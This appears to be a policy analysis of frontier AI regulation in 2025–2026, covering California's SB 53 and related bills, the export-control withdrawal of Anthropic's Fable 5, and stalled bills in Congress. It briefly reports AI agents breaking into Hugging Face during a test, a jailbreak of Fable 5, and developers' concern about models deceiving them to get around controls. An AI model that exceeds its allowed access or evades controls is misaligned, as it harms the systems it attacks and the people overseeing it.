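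None of the common explanations for why alarm fails to produce law fits the veto very well. Newsom was not fatalistic, he did not offer a voluntary pledge as a substitute, and he and Wiener belonged to the same party. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he hardly mentioned foreign rivals in his message. In Kingdon's terms, officials had recognised the problem while specialists still disagreed about the proposal, with Bengio and Li on opposite sides.

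### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom then asked Li to lead a study with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but it considered whether a government should regulate a harm that has not yet happened.

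They thought it could, arguing that sound policy rests on "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations, tests in which people deliberately attack a system, and the history of other technologies. They defined evidence this broadly because methods for testing AI are immature, whereas medicine can often rely on randomised trials. They also warned that early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse, as they were with the internet.

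Much of their advice concerned rules that produce information. Developers would publish their safety practices, employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, outsiders would test models, and the government would collect incident reports. Officials could then adjust the rules as they learned more. This would partly solve the problem that legislators acting on a forecast have no past disaster to study, and it would let them learn from experience, as Romano wanted, without giving the rules an expiry date. A March 2025 draft of the report, quoted in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), stressed the importance of "acting on policy windows" as well as ways of gathering knowledge.

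### SB 53 and what it left out

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with whistleblower protections, and he added many of the report's recommendations that summer, just after Congress declined to stop the states from regulating AI. Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Large developers must now publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model.

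| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
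| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, and the state could seek damages as well as fines | No general duty of care, and the state can seek only fines |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

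SB 1047's fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Even for the cheapest model the bill covered, they could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but it sets fines only for those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Voluntary commitments helped SB 53 pass. According to its opening findings, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently. Legislators could therefore make an existing practice compulsory, and Anthropic supported the bill. However, each company still writes its own standards. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise little.

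Some of SB 53's mildness comes from late bargaining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists changes made in response to opponents. Lawmakers deleted independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will make annual recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

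Expert advice cannot explain all of these cuts, because Bommasani and colleagues had recommended both outside evaluation and thresholds that officials could adapt. But calling SB 53 a law captured by industry would be too strong, since two industry groups still opposed it outright and three others wanted further amendments.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example because a model did something no user had asked for. SB 53 mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. For example, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging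 Face under SB 1047 but may not have had to under SB 53, assuming the models were above the compute threshold.

### Two laws about auditors, signed during an alarm

The two bills Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dealt with who should check AI systems. Legislators had introduced both on 21 February 2025, about seventeen months before the Hugging Face break-in.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025). The software industry's main lobby had written to the committee two weeks earlier to oppose it. The bill later became law, and it requires a state agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of whether an AI system complies with California law. Auditors may not review their own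 work or have interests that would impair their independence, much as Sarbanes–Oxley limited what accountants could sell to the companies they audited. An earlier draft would have started two years sooner and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, changed far more. It first proposed that private organisations certify AI models and that developers of certified models be almost immune from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. According to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certified company would have little reason to keep looking for dangers, and certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. McNerney weakened the immunity and later dropped it. His next version created a state commission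 that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would set minimum and advanced safety standards for audits. Lawmakers then removed the commission too.

The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive.

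Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 gives developers of frontier models any new duties. AB 1405 binds auditors, and a California State Senate press release calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". Neither law requires developers to be able to shut down a model, and LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* contrasts them on this point with SB 1047 and its "kill switch".

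The alarm cannot have prompted these bills, which were already a year and a half old, and lawmakers had little time left to strengthen them. The Senate gave SB 813 its final approval on 30 August, the day before the legislative session ended. The alarm grew in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of human extinction, but by then lawmakers could no longer amend the bills and Newsom could only sign or veto them. He had until the end of the month to act on SB 813 but signed it on 9 September, the day after he received it, so the alarm may have hastened his signature by a few weeks. It may also have helped to revive AB 1405, but that bill's later start and softer terms could explain the revival equally well.

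SB 1047 was still available as a finished proposal, and its shutdown and audit duties fitted the new worries. Under Kingdon's framework, one would expect someone to revive it. But a legislature with fixed deadlines can pass only the bills already before it, and in August 2026 the two bills that were ready were about auditors.

### New York, and how the issue became partisan

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and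 set up an office to oversee developers. In both states, governors from the same party as the legislative majority accepted disclosure requirements but rejected limits on release.

Agreement across parties has become harder to reach. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed since 2019. At first, neither party had a settled position on AI. Advocates could present a proposal as part of whichever policy field was least divisive, a tactic the study calls "subsystem shopping", and politicians of both parties trusted academics. Cooperation became harder as AI got tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones.

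Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, so the study provides little evidence about how partisanship stops bills from passing. But the history of SB 813 fits the point about strictness. Seven senators voted against the bill in January 2026, when it would have created a state commission, and none did in August, after lawmakers had removed the commission.

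### Suing OpenAI under existing law

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. He alleges that it was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His suit relies on law that predates modern AI by decades, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, a legal doctrine against conduct that endangers the community.

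The suit weakens the claim that the veto left California without any binding law against a careless developer. But lawsuits based on general doctrines are slow and uncertain. Californian counties and cities began a public nuisance case over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers did not settle until 2019. In Bonta's case, the court must first decide whether unsafe testing of an AI model counts as a nuisance. SB 1047 would have given him specific duties to cite, such as cybersecurity protections and a written safety protocol. It would also have let him seek a fine tied to the cost of the model if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to the public.

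### Did defeat and delay improve the law?

People who welcomed the veto can point to several gains. SB 1047's central ban depended on judging which risks were "unreasonable", and even experts had no agreed way to measure that. Its audits would have begun in January 2026, before California had any rules on who could call themselves an AI auditor. The extra year allowed time for a careful report and a law, SB 53, that at least one frontier developer supported. SB 53 also added provisions that SB 1047 lacked, such as a channel for the public to report incidents and regular confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Delay also removed SB 813's liability shield, which might have made AI less safe.

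Critics can answer that better evidence had little to do with the most important losses. Lawmakers could have dealt with immature auditing by starting audits later, and SB 53 scheduled them for 2030 until lawmakers removed that provision to satisfy opponents. The expert report also did not call for fines so small that a company with $500 million in revenue would barely notice them. The lasting harm is that California settled for a weaker rule; the delay itself probably mattered little, since SB 1047 would have taken effect only about a year before SB 53.

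The critics have the better case overall, although a stricter law might have prompted lawsuits and strengthened the campaign in Congress to override state rules. Lawmakers used the delay both to learn and to bargain, and the industry gained more from the bargaining.

Worry about future harm led California legislators to consider regulating frontier models in 2024, before any disaster, but it did not determine whether a bill became law. The strictest bill failed even though the governor agreed that waiting was dangerous, while SB 53, which binds developers, passed in a calmer year. The alarm of 2026 led to no new duties for developers in California. SB 53 is useful for finding out how companies manage catastrophic risk, but it does little to make them reduce it. A developer that publishes an honest assessment of a serious danger can still release the model if its own framework allows it.

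## US executive controls on AI models, June 2026

Neither Congress nor California had passed a law that could stop the release of a dangerous model, but on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two newest and most powerful models within hours. The administration used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not provide for any licensing of AI models.

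### From opposing rules to reviewing models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes mounting concern that such models could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on their own. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, so it matters who gets a model first. The harm was still a forecast, but the capability already existed, which probably made the danger easier to believe than a prediction tied to a date.

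Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of his National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review of models before release. He compared it to the FDA's approval of drugs (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also been talking to AI developers and other companies about the threat, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

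Concern about American competitiveness then weakened the plan without stopping it. It led Trump to postpone an order he was due to sign on 21 May. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

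### What the June order asked for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could give the government early access and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of essential services. These partners would receive the model before other customers.

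The order provided for up to 30 days of vetting before a model's release to other trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than the month described in news reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Taking part was voluntary, and the order said that its section on frontier models did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer may have given up little, since an essay in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a supporting statute, and the order cited none.

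The order was also narrow, testing only for hacking abilities. On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing that would also cover biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that speeds up AI research (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of a new model called Mythos 5. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent. About a day later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it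 cut off everyone's access to both.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) presents in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

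Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, the kind of early access the June order offered did not prevent the dispute. The government and the company had apparently never agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

### Is answering a question an export?

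The Commerce Department usually changes export rules through a public process in which companies can comment. It can avoid the delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to an explainer in Just Security. It had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

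Three days after the letter arrived, the law professor Rozenshtein wrote that its likely legal basis was plausible. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified several weaknesses in it. The letter applied to all foreign nationals, but the regulation it cited was about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter also cited a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security.

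The larger difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable gets answers but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

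The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. The House of Representatives also seems to have doubted that existing law was enough, because in January it passed a bill extending export controls to remote access.

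On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the letter. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great importance. The doctrine had been central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs that February. A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

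### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

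Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, thinks these events amount to licensing in practice. He made his fuller argument in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step created a licence, but the government now set the standard for a model, decided who could use it early and approved its public release. He added that after what happened to Anthropic, any request to another company carried an implied threat. In October, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the government's framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

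Some critics outside the Democratic Party agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites a prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory preapproval.

Conner calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's promise. The letter contradicted the order's spirit more than its text, because the order says only that its own section creates no licensing power, and Commerce relied on a different law. Conner's description fits the four weeks from 12 June to 8 July very well but is harder to apply to later releases. A true licence makes it illegal to release a product without permission, and nobody outside the process knows what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

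The administration defends its actions mainly on grounds of speed. It says a trusted company reported a working cyber weapon in a publicly available product, and that officials acted within about a day. Congress took five weeks to pass even Sarbanes–Oxley. The order also presents cooperation with developers as a way to improve security without "overly burdensome regulation". Keeping the hacking tests unpublished has some value too, because a public list could help a developer train a model to do badly on them. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

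### Criteria, appeals, equal treatment and durability

| | Voluntary framework | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated legal basis | Executive Order 14409 | Export control law | None made public |
| Legally binding | No | Yes | No |
| Published criteria | No | No | No |
| Means of challenge | The order creates no enforceable rights | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Negotiation |
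| Duration | Until a president cancels it | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to about 8 July |

Officials could easily correct the lack of published criteria. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that they keep the hacking tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Biden's order used public thresholds of this kind.

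A company that disagrees with the government has few good ways to appeal. Anthropic obeyed the government's letter and negotiated, and a customer brought the lawsuit. A developer losing sales every day can't easily wait for a court to rule, and a company that sues may also worry about how officials will treat its next model.

The evidence on whether the government treated AI companies equally is troubling but mixed. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product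 already in use.

Rasser calls the episode capture because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown without independent checks. That is too simple, since the competitor, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown too. But he is right to object to the procedure, because officials should not have to guess at an informant's motives when they could ask a neutral laboratory to repeat the test. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has carried out more than 40 evaluations of AI models, though it has a staff of only about 30.

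The next president could cancel the June order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. The legal authority for the letter will last longer because it comes from a statute. A future administration could therefore drop the review of new models but keep the power to shut one down overnight, which would be the worst combination for developers and for safety.

### Seven pages that nobody outside may read

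The White House said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish the text. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and a coalition called for the text's release in a letter. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit watchdog, filed a freedom of information request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, chiefly that the executive branch was deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products.

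The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. On 30 October they withheld all 30 records they had found (60 pages) and said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of advice to the president.

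The government had to list the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The first message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's announcement and more than five weeks before the framework's date. Officials were therefore approving early users before they had finished writing the rules. The only record listed on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

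The government can reasonably keep companies' customer lists and the details of hacking tests secret, but it is harder to believe that every sentence of a seven-page voluntary framework is too dangerous to publish. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

### Did it let Congress off?

Executive action, like a voluntary pledge, can reduce the pressure for a law. The June order gave cautious legislators a reason to wait, and in July the Congressional Research Service listed keeping the voluntary approach among their options. Anthropic's models also returned quickly, which removed the most obvious grievance.

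But the letter gave many people a new reason to want a statute. Anthropic responded by asking for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some in the industry even wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). By August members of Congress had introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. On this evidence, the episode strengthened the case for legislation more than it weakened it.

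But the new supporters did not all want the same law. People worried about AI want limits on developers, while developers who watched the June shutdown want limits on the president. Conner and Rasser would include both kinds of limits. Rasser proposes an independent agency that could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and impose a temporary order, followed by written findings within 30 days and court review. The agency could also start with milder measures than withdrawal, such as requiring a repair and closer monitoring.

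Urgency put the review of frontier models on the administration's agenda, since officials who had opposed such rules began drafting one within weeks of the Mythos announcement. A company then privately warned a cabinet secretary about Fable, and the government acted before the public heard about the warning, so officials did not need public demand to act.

Binding action followed, but it applied to one company for 18 days and left no general rule. It also matched the danger poorly, because the letter restricted only foreigners. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Americans also lost access, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

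## Congress and the AI alarm of September 2026

The executive branch alone imposed the controls of June 2026. Members of Congress introduced bills on frontier models that summer, but none was near a vote when September began. The next four weeks were the closest test so far of whether alarm about AI leads Congress to pass a binding law. AI systems had broken into real companies, researchers at the leading laboratories were warning of human extinction, members of both parties were sponsoring bills, and OpenAI was asking for regulation. Congress still passed no law on frontier models before the November elections.

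### An incident in July and an alarm in September

In July, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got into real computer systems. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some tests to add safeguards. Congress did not hurry. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had planned an AI markup, a session in which the committee amends a bill and votes on it, before the August recess. Cruz cancelled it to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

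The mood changed on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people in the field thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

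Two days later Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that the Democrat Chris Van Hollen separately asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess the risks of its models. Hawley gave two reasons for acting in a letter that Solender and Curi obtained for *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own report on the break-in had convinced him that the company had handled the test recklessly, and three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

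Hawley's letter is good evidence that the alarm moved frontier AI up the Senate's agenda. It also suggests that neither the break-in nor the forecasts would have done so alone. Senators had known about the break-in for weeks, and AI executives had been warning about extinction since 2023. The break-in made the forecasts easier to believe, and the forecasts gave people a reason to take it seriously even though no injuries had been reported. The essential facts about thalidomide were likewise available for months before they alarmed the American public.

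### OpenAI asks for a law

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, used Kingdon's term "policy window" and asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". He proposed common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and a duty to report incidents. He also wanted governments to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human direction. The rules would cover only the few companies developing the most capable models. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, which Reuters expected to happen in December (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

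Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in California. Lehane now endorsed four other California bills, saying the company had reconsidered some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". If we take him at his word, OpenAI changed its public position on rules that would bind it because it believed AI was advancing fast.

His preference for speed makes sense if the alternative is no law. Downs noticed that programmes founded during an alarm usually outlast it, and a weak statute might give officials something to strengthen later. But legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is ready, and OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviewed that plan and found that the plan's official evaluator could not stop a company from deploying a model. Under Anthropic's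 framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

The two leading companies therefore disagreed about the most important power in any such law. Lehane did want governments to set standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not explain who could enforce them against an unwilling company. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and one predictable national law might reassure investors. That is a reason to read OpenAI's proposals closely, but weak evidence of regulatory capture. Lehane promised to support bills that differed from his company's design. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation that their models broke into during testing, a duty that would have applied to OpenAI in July.

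### What the bills would have required

The bill with the best prospects came from three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by mid-September, so accounts of it come from aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers of the most capable models would have a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

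Other members had their own bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three bipartisan bills. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes a narrower one from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the strictest bill.

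| Sponsors | What companies would have to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Design the most capable models to prevent catastrophic risks | Block release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court |
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Publish a safety framework, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Oversee AI safety through the Commerce Department |
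| Senators Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have advanced systems assessed in a federal programme | Test for dangers such as loss of control, through the Energy Department |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Build a "kill switch" into powerful frontier models | Order a shutdown, through the Department of Homeland Security |
| Kennedy | Have a kill switch that the company controls | No control over the switch |
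| Sanders and Casar | Stop advanced development until safety rules exist, and never build "superintelligent AI" | Write the safety rules, through a federal regulator |

The Obernolte–Trahan bill, the Frontier Act, was the most comprehensive of the published bills but required relatively little of companies. Like California's SB 53, it relied on developers to describe their own safety practices. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A company that complied with SB 53 might have noticed the loss of state rules more than any new federal duty. Trahan called the bill "just the start". She also wanted oversight in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than in the national security agencies that ran the secret testing programme.

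Hawley said his bill with Blumenthal would formalise that programme. He was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted a process that guaranteed it would continue. The bill addresses one of the main objections to the June controls, which is that a later president could drop them at will.

The bills fit the July incident less well than the speeches suggested. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a power to block a model's public release would not by itself have prevented it. A company-controlled kill switch wouldn't have helped much either. Hawley complained that OpenAI's staff had learned what the agents were doing and failed to take drastic enough action, and Kennedy's bill would have left that decision with the company. The Lieu–Moran bill would have let officials intervene, but only if somebody had told them in time. A duty to report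 incidents quickly, like the one OpenAI proposed, or independent checks on models before companies use them internally would have addressed the failure more directly.

Cruz's description of the Thune bill also left out cyberattacks, the kind of harm that had caused the alarm. He wrote that the bill dealt with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks as well. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. At the height of the alarm, the senators were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government would have.

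### From momentum to standstill

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the Thune bill as early as the following week. Her report the next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go and called the bill the most likely route to action that year. Cantwell had already posted her concerns on X.

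President Trump intervened on 14 September with a post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", like the investigations into Russia and his two impeachments (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June gave that claim some support.

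Trump compared the warnings to impeachment, inviting his supporters to treat AI safety as another attack by his opponents. Polarisation usually begins this way, but not all Republicans followed him. Hawley kept pressing for a vote, and Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax". Tillis still wanted the industry to regulate itself first, and Congress could then turn some of the industry's rules into law.

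At a press conference on 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the extinction warnings overstated and opposed any moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Of the main bills, only the one from Sanders and Casar would have imposed a general pause. The Thune bill would have stopped only models that officials judged unsafe, and a safety framework or a federal test would slow a company far less than a pause. Johnson used his argument against the strictest proposal in Congress to reject regulation in general, telling reporters that the companies "can self-police".

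The calendar was another reason for opponents to wait. Rozen noted that the House planned to meet for only one more week before the 3 November election and then be away for six weeks, while the Senate planned to meet for three more weeks before the election. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote on AI because of the tight timetable and other priorities. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's posts.

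Lack of time only partly explains the outcome, since leaders decide how to use the time they have. In the summer of 2002, Congress was also months from an election, and it passed Sarbanes–Oxley a month after WorldCom admitted its false accounts. Legislators that year feared going home without a law. In 2026, voters worried more about the economy and healthcare than about AI, so Republican leaders risked little by leaving Washington without an AI law.

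People who wanted a federal law disagreed about preemption. Under the Thune bill, states could not have enforced their own rules on certain AI risks, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons. The Frontier Act's three-year limit on preemption was a compromise. It had been in the draft since early June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI. Because preemption would expire after three years, deadlock in Congress would eventually restore state laws.

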